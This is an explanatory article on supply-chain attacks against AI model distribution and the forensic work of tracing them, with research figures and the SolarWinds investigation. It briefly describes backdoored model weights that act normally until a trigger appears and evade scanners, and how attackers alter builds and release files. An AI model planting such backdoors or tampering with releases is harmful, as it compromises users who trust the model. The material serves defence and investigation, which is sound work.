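# Software supply-chain attacks on AI model distribution, and how the weak point is found

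## How an AI model reaches its users and where it can be altered

A software supply-chain attack reaches a program's users through the people and machines that make or deliver it. The attacker alters one thing upstream, such as a file on a download site or a library that many programs share, and users then install the altered version themselves, often during a routine update. This can compromise thousands of computers without the attacker having to break into each one.

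A distribution channel is a route by which a finished model or program reaches its users. AI developers use the same channels as other software developers, including container images, installers, update servers and the registries from which programs fetch code libraries. They also use model hubs, which are public sites where anyone can upload and download models. The best-known hub, run by the company Hugging Face, holds over two million models. When a malicious release turns up in a channel, the operator can usually delete the file within minutes. Finding out how it got there takes longer, and until someone does, the attacker may be able to repeat the attack.

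Following one open-weight model (a model its developer publishes for anyone to run) from training to a user's laptop helps show where an investigator would have to look.

### From training data to a laptop

The developer gathers text, trains the model on it and obtains the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. *Sentry* (2025), a proposal for authenticating models and datasets, points out that developers download datasets and earlier models from hubs and later publish their results there. Employees with access to the training job can change the weights, and so can a stranger whose text ends up in the training data. Users can check almost none of this, because nobody can tell from the weights what went into them. As a remedy, *Atlas* (2025) proposes that every step from data preparation to deployment leave a signed record containing the hash of the previous record. A hash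 is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. A user could learn from these records which dataset the developer used, but not whether someone had tampered with the dataset before the first record.

The developer then saves the weights to disk, along with a settings file, a tokenizer (the table that splits text into the units the model works with) and often a chat template (a small script that formats each conversation before it reaches the model). Many models still store their weights in pickle, an old Python format that is a security risk because it can run code when a program loads the file. The newer safetensors format, by contrast, holds only numbers.

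Full-precision weights are too large for most personal computers, so they are rounded to fewer bits, a step called quantization, and packed into GGUF, a format for running language models locally that holds weights, settings and chat template in one file. A third party with no tie to the developer usually does this conversion, and it is probably the least documented stage of distribution. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained a usable file, and asked whether an outsider could repeat each conversion from the published information and get the same bytes. No publisher had recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings needed for this check, and the GGUF format has no field for them. The files can still be checked in principle. The source weights and calibration data were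 available for 148 repositories, and when Liu and Tsai supplied two details that the publishers of four repositories had left out, they reproduced seven of eight converted files exactly on one common type of processor. Ordinary users don't have the missing details and are unlikely to attempt the check.

The publisher then uploads the model to the hub. Anyone with the publishing account's password or access token can add or replace files, as can the hub's staff or an intruder in its systems. Users can view the change history and the results of the hub's scans. Hugging Face, for example, scans every file for malware at each change, according to its *Malware Scanning*. Publishers can also sign their changes with a personal key. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the key guarantees the file's origin but not its safety.

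A program on the user's side fetches the model by name, normally through a download library. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, its library stores each file under its hash and each version under the identifier of the change that produced it. A user can therefore pin one exact version, which protects against files that are swapped later but not against a file that was already bad when the version was pinned.

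Finally, a runtime, the program that computes the model's answers, loads the file. The application's author decides whether loading it can also run code shipped with the model, often without thinking of this as a decision. Several common loading functions have a safe and an unsafe setting, and the author chooses between them in a single line of code.

### The code that carries the model

A second chain runs beside the first, since the download library, the runtime and the application around them are ordinary software.

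| Stage | Who can change it | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository, where programmers keep the code | Maintainers, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts | The code and its history, if public |
| Build pipeline, the automated jobs that turn source code into a release (also called CI/CD) | Anyone who can edit the jobs; the makers of any outside tool that runs inside them; the operator of the build machines | Very little, unless the job leaves a signed record |
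| Package registry, a public store of code libraries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript | Anyone with the right to publish for the project; the registry's operators | File hashes, and signed build records where they exist |
| Container image, a ready-to-run bundle of a program, its libraries and sometimes a model | Whoever assembles the image or supplies a part of it | A published checksum, where there is one |
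| Installer and update server | The vendor and its hosting company | The vendor's signature on the installer; seldom anything about the update |

Some of these checks are easy to perform. PyPI (2024) displays signed build records on a page for each file and also lets programs retrieve them automatically. Hugging Face publishes checksums for the container images in the catalogue it runs with the computer maker Dell, along with a ready-made command for comparing them (*Dell Enterprise Hub supply chain security*). However, a checksum is only as trustworthy as the site that hosts it, because an attacker who controls a download site can replace both the installer and the checksum beside it.

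The supply chains for the model and for the software that loads it meet on the user's machine, and a fault in either is enough to compromise the user. Even an unaltered model is unsafe to load with an altered library.

### The forms an attack can take

*Supply chain threats*, part of the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework for securing software builds, sorts attacks by where in the supply chain they occur. Most attacks on models and the software around them take one of eight forms.

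- A lookalike name. The attacker publishes something under a name close to a popular one and waits for typing errors, as one did with the JavaScript package Browserify.
- A malicious upload. The attacker opens an account on a hub and offers a model with an attractive description and a file that runs hostile code on loading.
- A stolen publishing token. Such a token is a secret that lets its holder upload a release in a project's name. The attacker finds one in a carelessly published log and uploads version 2.1 of a library whose maintainers had stopped at 2.0.
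- A compromised build job. The source code is clean, but the attacker's code runs during the build and alters the product, as in the SolarWinds case.
- A replaced release file. The attacker leaves the build alone and swaps the finished file. At the software company Codecov, an attacker with leaked credentials put an altered file into the cloud storage from which users downloaded directly.
- A compromised dependency. A project changes nothing, yet a library that it draws in turns hostile. The JavaScript package event-stream became dangerous in this way, through a small component under an attacker's control.
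- An altered update server. The attacker changes the file that an installed program collects at its next update, so that users receive it without doing anything.
- Altered weights. The attacker retrains a popular model so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor, and uploads the copy. A scanner that looks for hostile code has nothing to find.

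Attackers combine these methods. They can use a token stolen from one project to publish a malicious release, which then becomes a compromised dependency for every project that uses it. The compromise that the last victim finds may therefore look little like the one that began the attack.

### Signatures, attestations, trusted publishing and logs

Four techniques are meant to reveal such alterations. Each one verifies something different, though vendors tend to mention them together, and an investigator who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion when a check passes.

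A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that a file has not changed since the holder of a certain key or identity signed it. The signer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A model consists of many files, so the signer lists their hashes and signs the list. NVIDIA does this just before it publishes a model in its catalogue, and its list covers the weights, settings and tokenizer. The model-signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) accepts several kinds of key, so companies can use those they already have. OpenSSF would also like hubs to sign each model at upload with the uploader's identity and display the result.

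A thief with the key can sign as validly as its owner, and a dishonest owner can sign a hostile file. The signature is also silent about any file that the signer left off the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) <br>

describes this as common practice: teams sign the weights or the container image and leave out templates and other small files, which then remain open to change. Signing the whole bundle, and checking it when the model runs, would have stopped the attack that *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* demonstrates. Converted models raise a further difficulty. If the person who made a GGUF file signs it, the user learns who made it, but as Liu and Tsai point out, a cheating converter can sign a backdoored file just as well, and nothing in the signature ties the file to the developer's original weights.

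Long-lived signing keys are a target for theft, so many open-source projects now use Sigstore, a free signing service that does not need them. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the process. The build job first gets a token confirming its identity from its platform, such as GitHub. It then creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks the token and returns a short-lived certificate binding the key to that identity. The job signs the file and discards the private key. The hash, signature and certificate are recorded in a public log, where anyone can look them up.

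A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and which build job produced a file. Under the SLSA specification, which *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) summarises, it can include the build system's identity, the build instructions and parameters, and the hashes of the dependencies. The programmer Simon Willison showed the attestation for a release of his own tool. It listed the build job, the repository, the package's hash and a reference to a log entry, which identified the exact version of the source code.

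A genuine attestation does not prove that the source code was harmless or that nobody interfered with the build while it ran. An attacker who gets inside the authorised build job can produce a hostile file with a genuine attestation. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, a valid attestation proves access to an identity during the build, and the user still has to decide whether to trust that identity. Attestations are more useful for detecting changes. If every earlier release came from one repository and the new one comes from another, or has no attestation, a program can detect the difference without understanding the code. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* makes this case for recording them in the lock file, which lists the exact versions of a Python project's dependencies. Neither signatures nor attestations reveal which registry delivered a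 package after the build, because, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) observes, the same signed package has identical signatures on two registries.

With trusted publishing, a registry accepts uploads from a named build job that uses short-lived credentials instead of a stored token. On PyPI, the maintainers register the repository and the job once. At each release, the job presents its identity token, and if it matches the registration, PyPI issues an upload token that expires after 15 minutes. npm's *Trusted publishers* describes a similar arrangement for JavaScript. Hugging Face brought the method to model repositories on 8 June 2026 (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026).

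Trusted publishing removes the secret that thieves most often look for, but shifts the risk to the build job. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for trusted publishing equates a weak build job with a stolen credential. It notes that, by default, anyone with unconditional write access to the repository can also change the job that publishes from it. Seth Michael Larson of the Python Software Foundation, in a guide for registries, calls the method safer than stored tokens but "not a panacea". A project that adopts trusted publishing but forgets to revoke its old token also remains vulnerable to theft of that token.

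A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signatures and attestations. The log's operator arranges the entries in a tree of hashes whose topmost hash depends on every entry below it, so altering an old entry would change the topmost hash, and outside parties who keep earlier copies would notice. An attacker who signs with a stolen identity therefore leaves a permanent, dated trace. But the operator also admits bad entries, and Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) stresses that the benefit depends on someone watching the log. The security firm worked on a tool that alerts maintainers when an entry appears under their identity. Sigstore's *Threat Model* asks users to monitor how others use their identities. If no one does, the log can still help an investigator work out when a bad release was made, but by then users will have installed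 it.

### How far flagged models spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined on a large scale whether anybody uses these checks when loading a model. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its database by January 2026. The flags cover files that can run code when loaded, hidden changes to a model's architecture, and unsafe operations while the model runs. Nguyen and colleagues then searched public code on GitHub for the models' names and traced derived models and applications on Hugging Face.

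Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one code repository, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories. A further search found 657 of the models in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face, and 68 in repositories that produce software packages, mostly container images.

The spread to derived models was narrower. Developers had used 136 of the flagged models (0.8%) as the starting point for 419 others, and four of the 136 accounted for about half of these descendants. Scanners had also flagged 43 of the 419. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, only 57 had a flagged parent. As far as the scans can show, then, most flagged models did not inherit the problem from a known bad ancestor. But the scans may miss a good deal. One widely used sentiment-analysis model, with over 655,000 downloads, had 24 descendants. Most of these had not been scanned, and only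 four of the 24 had moved to the safetensors format.

These figures measure exposure, not the number of infected systems. The flags come from automated scanners, the most-mentioned model is a test file Hugging Face made for its own use, and a model's name in a program does not prove that the program ever loaded it. Nguyen and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a closer reading of a smaller set of Python files. For 289 flagged models, they identified 554 places where code would load the model in a way relevant to its flag. In 553 of them, the code lacked the corresponding safeguard or switched it off. In the recurring patterns of use, they found no check of a hash, a signature or a model's origin. None of the 289 models carried a backdoor flag, so the result applies to files that can run code, not to altered weights.

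### Altered stage, entry point and weak point

If users do not check, the vendor or the hub has to explain a bad release, usually after the damage is done. They often report a "root cause", which can mean any of three things. The altered stage is where the attacker changed what users receive. The entry point is the first unauthorised access that led to the bad release. A weak point is a flaw, exposed secret or setting that made the entry or a later step possible, and one attack can use several.

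In an invented example, a firm offers a desktop program for running language models. In March one of its programmers pastes the password of a test server into a public bug report, and on 9 April an attacker uses it to log in. The test server also holds a key to the firm's download site, which a former employee left there years ago for convenience. On 2 May the attacker uses the key to replace the installer with a malicious one, and on 8 May a customer complains of a virus warning. The exposure window, the time during which users could download the malicious installer, is six days.

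The altered stage is the download site, and the entry point is the login to the test server on 9 April. The two weak points are the password in the bug report and the forgotten key. The firm could truthfully name any of these as the cause in a press statement, and each would suggest a different repair. Restoring the installer ends the exposure but leaves the attacker free to replace it again. Changing the key to the download site prevents that, but the attacker still has access to the test server and whatever else it holds. The firm can claim to have removed the attacker's access only after it has also changed the password and looked for other access the attacker may have set up since April.

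Each also requires different evidence. The firm can identify the altered stage in an afternoon by comparing the installer on the site with the one its build job produced. To find the entry point, it needs login records from April, and many firms delete such records after a few weeks. It is harder still to prove that the attacker got the password from the bug report. Even if someone remembers that the password was there, a login record shows only that the attacker knew it, not where they read it, so the firm might have to settle for a likely explanation.

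Some attackers upload a malicious model under their own account, or under a lookalike name, without breaking into anything. The weak point is then the hub's checks or the user who loaded the file.

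## How investigators work back from a bad release to the entry point

After a break-in, investigators start from the bad file and work backwards. Two US government bodies publish general guidance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes federal agencies through an incident phase by phase in its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021). The standards institute NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), leaves out detailed instructions on the grounds that methods change too often for a fixed document. It lists what an analysis should establish, including the order of events, the systems involved in each and the root causes. For a bad release, investigators also need methods from software supply-chain security, which can show at what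 stage someone altered the file.

### Preserving the evidence

A vendor that discovers a malicious release will want to delete it, reinstall servers and change passwords. These steps are necessary but can destroy evidence. Reinstalling a build server, for example, erases the login records stored on it. CISA therefore tells agencies to collect all the evidence before they remove malicious code and reinstall machines. They should gather logs from the edge of the network, from inside it and from individual computers. If a computer needs closer examination, they should copy its memory as well as its disk, since some malicious programs run only in memory. CISA also asks for a detailed register of the evidence, and Nelson and colleagues want investigators to record their own actions. Without such notes, someone reading the logs later could mistake an investigator's login for the attacker's.

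Users may still be installing the malicious file during the investigation, and Nelson and colleagues concede that a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick recovery. The vendor can copy the file and its registry entry within minutes and then withdraw the file. Stolen credentials are harder to deal with, because leaving one active might show investigators where the attacker goes next but might also let the attacker publish another release. CISA lists changing passwords and keys among the measures for containing an attack, which come before the clean-up. It also warns that intruders may be watching the response, and advises against sending malware samples to public analysis services, which could tip them off.

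### Comparing the published file with its source

To find the altered stage, investigators can make three comparisons, each covering a different part of the route from source code to user.

| Comparison | Where to look if the two differ |
|---|---|
| The published file and the file that left the build job | The registry or download site, and anyone who could upload there |
| The file that left the build job and an independent rebuild from the same source | The build job, its tools and the machines it ran on |
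| The source code used and the code the maintainers approved | The source repository |

The first comparison is easy if the build job recorded a hash of its output. If no build ran for the release, someone uploaded the file directly, perhaps with a stolen token.

The second comparison depends on reproducible builds. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, define these as builds in which the same source always gives bit-for-bit identical results, so that independent builders can check one another. Comparing a compromised build with a clean one therefore exposes the tampering. The technique would have helped with Webmin, a tool for administering servers. According to SLSA, the attacker changed Webmin's build infrastructure to use source files that differed from those in the repository. Anyone reviewing the repository would have found nothing wrong. *Software Distribution Transparency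 and Auditability* (2017) proposes a permanent monitor that rebuilds every changed package in a software archive. Under this proposal, the archive is responsible if the hashes differ, because it published a file that nobody can derive from the source.

Most published software does not meet this standard. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) collected 12,180 recent releases of popular Python packages from PyPI. They excluded 1,731 with compiled components, which neither of their two rebuilding tools handles, and tried to rebuild the other 10,449. Oracle's Macaron produced a package for 68.0% of them and Google's OSS Rebuild for 56.5%. Only 15.4% of Macaron's packages and 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's were identical to the published ones. With either tool, comparing hashes alone would have cleared about one in ten of the releases they tried to rebuild.

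Most of the variation that Dietrich and White examined was harmless and came from descriptive files inside the package. One such file names the version of the packaging tool, so a newer version of the tool changes the hash. Dietrich and White wrote a program, daleq4py, to filter out these differences. It turns each package into a list of facts, including a hash of every code file, and applies fixed rules that remove comments, line endings, tool versions and other details that don't affect behaviour. It then compares what remains. Any change to a working line of code should still show up. Among releases where they had confirmed that the rebuild used the original source, 60.2% of Macaron's packages and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's were equivalent to the published ones under these rules. The rest are not necessarily suspicious, because the rules do not yet cover every harmless difference. The rules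 rest on careful human review, without a machine-checked proof.

Investigators can also rebuild from the wrong source version. For release 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun, Macaron used the source version named in the attestation, which was the one that had started the release job. The release also included a later change that raised the version number, so Macaron built 1.5.1 instead. The result did not match, even though the attestation was genuine and no one had attacked anything. Project owners can also move a tag, the label that marks a release in the source history, to different code after publication. Investigators should therefore keep a copy of the code they rebuild and record its exact identifier.

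A matching rebuild does not prove that the release is safe either. If an attacker altered the source code, even an uncompromised build system will reproduce the malicious file exactly. The same can happen if both builds use a compromised compiler, which is why *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) stresses the need for trusted build tools. A match does let investigators concentrate on the source and on the tools that the two builds share.

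Rebuilding works best as a routine check before a problem occurs, but *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) reports very few independent verifiers and no known package manager or app store that uses their results. Investigators therefore usually have to attempt the rebuild after a bad release, when some of the original tools may no longer be available. Unavailable build dependencies accounted for 18.9% of Macaron's failures in Dietrich and White's test.

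AI software is even harder to rebuild exactly, because many of its libraries contain compiled code for graphics processors. Liu and Tsai rebuilt some converted model files exactly, but checking the original weights the same way would mean repeating the training.

### Attestations and upload records

The records that accompany a release can narrow the search further. In-toto, a framework for documenting a software supply chain, has each step produce signed metadata so a user can check whether a file came from the expected steps. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that SLSA's build attestations use in-toto's format. With a complete set of these records, an investigator could follow a file from step to step and look for where its hash changes unexpectedly.

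Investigators should also compare the attestation with what they expect for the package, as SLSA recommends, because an attacker who builds from an unofficial copy of the repository can have a genuine attestation that names that copy as the source.

The records may also be incomplete. Users of in-toto write rules about which files may enter each step. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) points out that, by default, the check accepts files that no rule mentions, unless the list of rules ends with one that forbids everything else. SLSA version 1.0 does not require a complete list of dependencies. An investigator who finds no suspicious library in an attestation therefore can't conclude that the build used none.

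Investigators also have to decide whether to trust the machine that made the provenance record. *Kettle* (2026) argues that provenance without a hardware basis is only a claim. It proposes building software in a protected area of the processor, which would sign a report containing the hash of the provenance document. An attacker would then have to compromise the processor itself to forge the document. Few vendors are likely to have such a system when an attack occurs. If investigators suspect the build platform, they should give little weight to its attestations and rely on an independent rebuild.

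Registries keep upload records too, but how much of them is public varies widely. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares five registries. npm names the account behind an upload, while crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, does so only for uploads made without trusted publishing. PyPI names a publisher only for uploads with an attestation, and 40% of the sampled packages had an attestation on at least one release. Maven Central, which serves Java, requires a signature on every file, but the records examined did not name the uploader. The RubyGems records had no publisher field.

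A missing attestation can point to a stolen token, because an attacker who uploads directly skips the build job that would have created the attestation. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. In Santos-Grueiro's test, the rule blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. One legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of those failures. The rule also misses many attacks. In a census of attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had earlier evidence for the rule to compare with a malicious release. Of 17 malicious releases that the rule flagged, the attackers could have got 15 past it by using their existing access to add evidence. A missing attestation is a good reason to examine the publishing tokens first, but investigators need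 other evidence to confirm that one was stolen.

### From the altered stage to the entry point

Once investigators know which stage was altered, they list every identity that could have made the change. The list includes people, automated jobs, forgotten keys, and the staff of any outside company that runs the system. For each identity, they check whether it was active at the time, what address it connected from, and whether that activity was normal. CISA recommends keeping a baseline of normal activity for this comparison, because intruders often use valid accounts and the system's own tools.

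At the invented firm from the previous section, the installer changed on 2 May. Three employees, an upload script and the hosting company can write to the download site, and so can anyone with the former employee's key. The site's log shows that someone used this key on 2 May, for the first time in years. The firm then has to find every place where the key was stored and investigate each one in the same way. One copy was on the test server, and another may still be on the former employee's laptop, which has been in a drawer since the employee left. The test server's log shows a login from an unfamiliar address on 9 April, with a valid password. The firm looks for copies of that password, finds one in the public bug report and sees no sign of any earlier intrusion.

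Investigators identify the credential the attacker used, where it was stored, and who could read it there, then repeat these steps until they reach an unauthorised access that no earlier one explains. The questions CISA wants them to answer as they do this include which accounts the intruder controlled, whether the intruder moved between machines, and whether the intruder left another way in. Nelson and colleagues add that investigators should examine systems the attacker might have targeted, since a superficial search can let the attack continue elsewhere unnoticed.

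### Testing rival explanations

At each step, several explanations may fit the evidence. Bayes' rule offers a way of weighing them. Each explanation has a prior chance, which is how likely it seemed before the new evidence, and a likelihood, which is how probable that evidence would be if the explanation were true. Investigators multiply the two and divide by the sum of these products over all the explanations:

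P(explanation given evidence) = prior × likelihood ÷ sum of all (prior × likelihood)

Suppose a malicious Python package appears on a registry. Investigators find that the source code under the release tag is clean and that the package has a valid attestation from the project's usual build job.

| Explanation | Prior chance | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | Revised chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
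| Stolen publishing token | 40% | 0.05 | 0.020 | about 6% |
| Compromised build job | 30% | 0.90 | 0.270 | about 87% |
| Altered source | 20% | 0.10 | 0.020 | about 6% |
| Altered server | 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 | about 1% |

The products add up to 0.312, so the probability of a compromised job is 0.270 divided by 0.312, or about 87%. A compromised job would naturally produce a valid attestation alongside clean source code. The stolen token was the most likely explanation at first but drops to 6%, because an attacker who uploads directly would seldom have an attestation from the project's own job. If the attacker had altered the source, the change would normally be visible under the tag, unless they moved the tag back afterwards. A file swapped on the server would no longer match the hash in the attestation.

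The result depends heavily on how carefully the investigators read the attestation. Suppose they checked that it was valid but not which repository and job it named. An attacker with a stolen token might have attached an attestation from a job of their own, so the likelihood under the stolen-token explanation should be higher, perhaps 0.5. The chance of a compromised build job then falls to about 55%, and the chance of a stolen token rises to 41%. The method also assumes that one of the four explanations is true, so it cannot identify a dishonest maintainer if the investigators did not list that possibility.

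Even the original 87% covers only the stage at which the attacker altered the package, not how they reached it. They could have taken over a maintainer's account and edited the build job, compromised an outside tool that runs inside it, or broken into the build platform. Suppose each route had a prior probability of 10%, which adds up to the 30% for the build job. The clean tag and valid attestation are equally likely under all three, so each rises to about 29%. This evidence makes the build job much more likely as the stage, but it doesn't help investigators tell which route the attacker took. For that, they need other evidence, such as the job's change history, the exact versions of the tools it used, or the platform's login records.

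An investigation can stop when one explanation accounts for all the evidence and no other explanation does. It should cover which releases are malicious and which are clean, when the bad file appeared, and which identity published it. For the invented firm, the theft of a current employee's password might explain the altered installer, but not why the attacker used a forgotten key. A good explanation should also predict traces that investigators have not yet looked for. If they find new signs of compromise, CISA tells them to return to the analysis stage, which aims to discover at least part of the attack chain.

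### Why tracing fails

Time is probably the most common obstacle, because organisations delete old logs to save money and storage, and an attacker may have been inside for months before anyone notices. If the time from entry to discovery is longer than the relevant log's retention period, any records of the entry in that log will have been deleted.

If T > R, the entry is not in the logs.

At the invented firm, T is 29 days, from 9 April to 8 May. If the test server keeps its logs for two weeks, the oldest record on the day of discovery dates from 24 April. The firm can still see someone using the old key on 2 May, provided the download site keeps its own logs for at least a week, but the record of the login that began the attack is gone. A retention period of 30 days would be just enough to keep it. But deletion continues until someone stops it, so the firm would still lose the record if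 it waited two days before saving the logs. The retention period therefore has to cover T plus any such delay.

The log that recorded the attacker's entry is often on a neglected machine. Keeping the download site's logs for a year would not have helped the firm identify the login to the test server, and neither would a public transparency log, which does not record logins.

Logs can also disappear early if an intruder with administrator rights deletes them or an employee reinstalls a machine too soon. Logs were deleted in the October 2026 case at LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly copying log data to a small number of separate servers, which makes it harder for someone who controls one machine to erase the only record.

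Some events are never logged. A web server may record page visits but not the contents of the requests, and a busy system may save only a sample. The makers of cPGuard, a security product for web servers, ran into such a gap. Even a good log covers only part of an attack. In an example from *FuseChain* (2026), web traffic logs show the delivery of a malicious program, but only records of running processes show its execution, and only network metadata shows its contact with the attacker. Investigators have to match these records by time, and the clocks behind them may differ.

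*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an attack such records reveal. The researchers ran seven attacks on test machines while simulated users browsed, worked and installed updates. Most of the attacks used real malicious packages, and one used a tampered AI model. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each attack from the victims' logs. The best single type of log revealed fewer than 40% of the expected steps. Combining two complementary types revealed about 1.6 times as many, but which logs they used mattered more than how many.

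Linking the steps was harder than finding them. The reconstruction could not trace any of the eight links between consecutive steps through a continuous chain of events. Four links were plausible because the steps occurred within 40 minutes of each other, but the other four had gaps of between 1.8 and almost 145 hours. Traces of the attacks were also sparse, appearing in 635 of some 222,000 records for the tampered model and 51 of 188,000 for one attack through npm packages. Tan and colleagues used deliberately simple, general rules, and a human expert would probably have made more connections. They also studied the computers that ran the malicious software, and a vendor investigating its own build system might have better records. Still, their manual check confirmed that the expected traces were in the logs, so the broken links did not mean that the evidence was missing.

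If five programmers publish with the same token, the registry's record identifies the token but not the person or machine that used it. Investigators must then examine five computers, any of which may have had its operating system reinstalled since. If the token is also stored in a build system, they have a sixth place to search.

Sometimes an attacker had several ways in, and each would have been enough. If the invented firm's test server had also run outdated software with a known flaw, the attacker would not have needed the password. A log showing a login with the password would settle the question. If that log is gone, reasoning alone cannot rule out either explanation. The firm should then fix both weak points and admit that it does not know which one the attacker used.

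Finally, much of the evidence may belong to other companies. A typical project keeps its code with one company, builds it on another's machines and publishes it through a registry run by a third. Each holds login records that the project cannot see and deletes them on its own schedule. Tan and colleagues list limited access among the basic constraints on any reconstruction, along with sampling and retention. CISA makes agencies that hire outside investigators responsible for arranging access to systems hosted elsewhere. A small open-source project may have no contract that entitles it to such access, and the records may be deleted before it finds the right person to ask.

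## SolarWinds and 3CX, two investigations of a vendor's build system

SolarWinds, which sells tools for monitoring company networks, learned from outsiders in December 2020 that its build machines had been putting malicious code into its products. 3CX, which makes software for business phone calls, learned the same about its own build machines in March 2023, also from outsiders. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), in *Batten Down Your Packages*, Google's guidance on supply-chain attacks, still count both among the few events that shaped the security industry's idea of such an attack. Investigators traced both attacks to the build system, but they found out how the intruders had got into the company only in the 3CX case.

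### From a signed update to a build server

The security company FireEye gave the first detailed public account of the SolarWinds attack. It was also one of the victims, as iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* notes. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), published on 13 December, begins with the file that let the intruders in, an update to SolarWinds' monitoring program Orion. It does not describe how FireEye noticed them in its own network. One component of the update contained a backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer, which FireEye named SUNBURST. After waiting up to two weeks, SUNBURST contacted the attackers' server and took commands from it, disguising the traffic as Orion's own.

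The component had a SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020, and customers had downloaded it from SolarWinds' own website. If an attacker had swapped the file on the website, the replacement would normally have failed signature verification, so the attacker had most likely changed the file before SolarWinds signed it, unless they had stolen the signing key. SolarWinds also established that the intruders had not modified its source repository, so they had probably made the change during the build.

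SolarWinds brought in the security company CrowdStrike and the accounting firm KPMG. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published in May 2021, CrowdStrike searched the company's systems as a whole, while KPMG inspected the build machines in detail, along with old firewall and access logs. The investigators found a program, named much like an ordinary Windows component, on the disk of a build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, published on 11 January 2021 and named after this implant, explains how it worked.

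SUNSPOT started whenever the server did and checked every second whether Microsoft's build tool was running. If the tool was building Orion, SUNSPOT backed up one source file and replaced it with a copy containing SUNBURST before the compiler read it. SUNSPOT restored the original when the build ended, so a programmer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen clean code.

The attackers tried to avoid failed builds, which would have sent the developers looking for the cause. For example, SUNSPOT replaced the source file only if it matched the version it expected. It also recorded the date and time of each swap in an encrypted log. CrowdStrike could read the log format because the key was inside the program, but the sample log it published comes from a test machine, and CrowdStrike does not mention recovering a log from SolarWinds.

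A code review, a signature check and a provenance attestation would all have missed this attack. Rebuilding the software on a clean machine would have exposed it by producing a different file. SolarWinds now uses a version of that check, building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results.

### A starting date that moved

| Date | Event | Evidence |
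|---|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Intruders have access to SolarWinds' systems | Traces that investigators had found by May 2021 |
| 4 September 2019 | Start of the timeline that SolarWinds published in January 2021 | Suspicious activity on internal systems |
| October 2019 | Intruders test whether they can insert code into Orion | Changes in that month's release |
| 20 February 2020 | Intruders compile the copy of SUNSPOT found on the server | Timestamp in the program |
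| 24 March 2020 | SolarWinds signs the component that FireEye later analysed | Date of the signature |
| June 2020 | Intruders remove SUNBURST from the build system | SolarWinds' investigation |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack | SolarWinds' own statement |

The first two dates are successive estimates of when the attack began. Krebs on Security (2021), citing SolarWinds' statement, reported that the attackers first compromised the development environment on 4 September 2019. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* described the September activity only as the earliest suspicious activity its forensic teams had identified so far. By May 2021, the company had evidence that the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before the October test. Early reports often give the date of the oldest trace yet found, which readers can easily mistake for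 the start of the attack.

If the intruders had access by January 2019, at least 23 months passed before SolarWinds heard of the attack. By the rule in the previous section, the company would have needed nearly two years of logs from the first machine the intruders entered, and it did not know which machine that was. The May report mentions historical logs but not how far back they went.

SolarWinds may also have missed two chances to discover the attack sooner. When it looked back through support requests, it found two incidents that it thought might be related to SUNBURST. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies without finding the cause. The second came in November 2020, when a correct diagnosis would have revealed the attack only a few weeks sooner.

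### Three candidates for the first access

In its May report, SolarWinds named three likely ways in, without ruling out others:

- a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw for which no fix exists yet) in another company's application or device
- brute force, such as password spraying, in which the attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts
- social engineering, such as a phishing message written for a particular employee

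SolarWinds said it did not know "precisely when or how" the intruders had first gained access, but it ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also wrote that it did not know when or how they got in.

Computer Weekly's *SolarWinds chases multiple leads in breach investigation* had reported earlier that the attackers probably used both a zero-day in Microsoft Office 365 and stolen credentials. According to ChannelE2E's timeline, Microsoft denied in February 2021 that Office 365 was the initial entry point. SolarWinds' May report confirms that the intruders had been in its Office 365 environment but does not list Office 365 as a way in. They might have reached the company's email after breaking in somewhere else.

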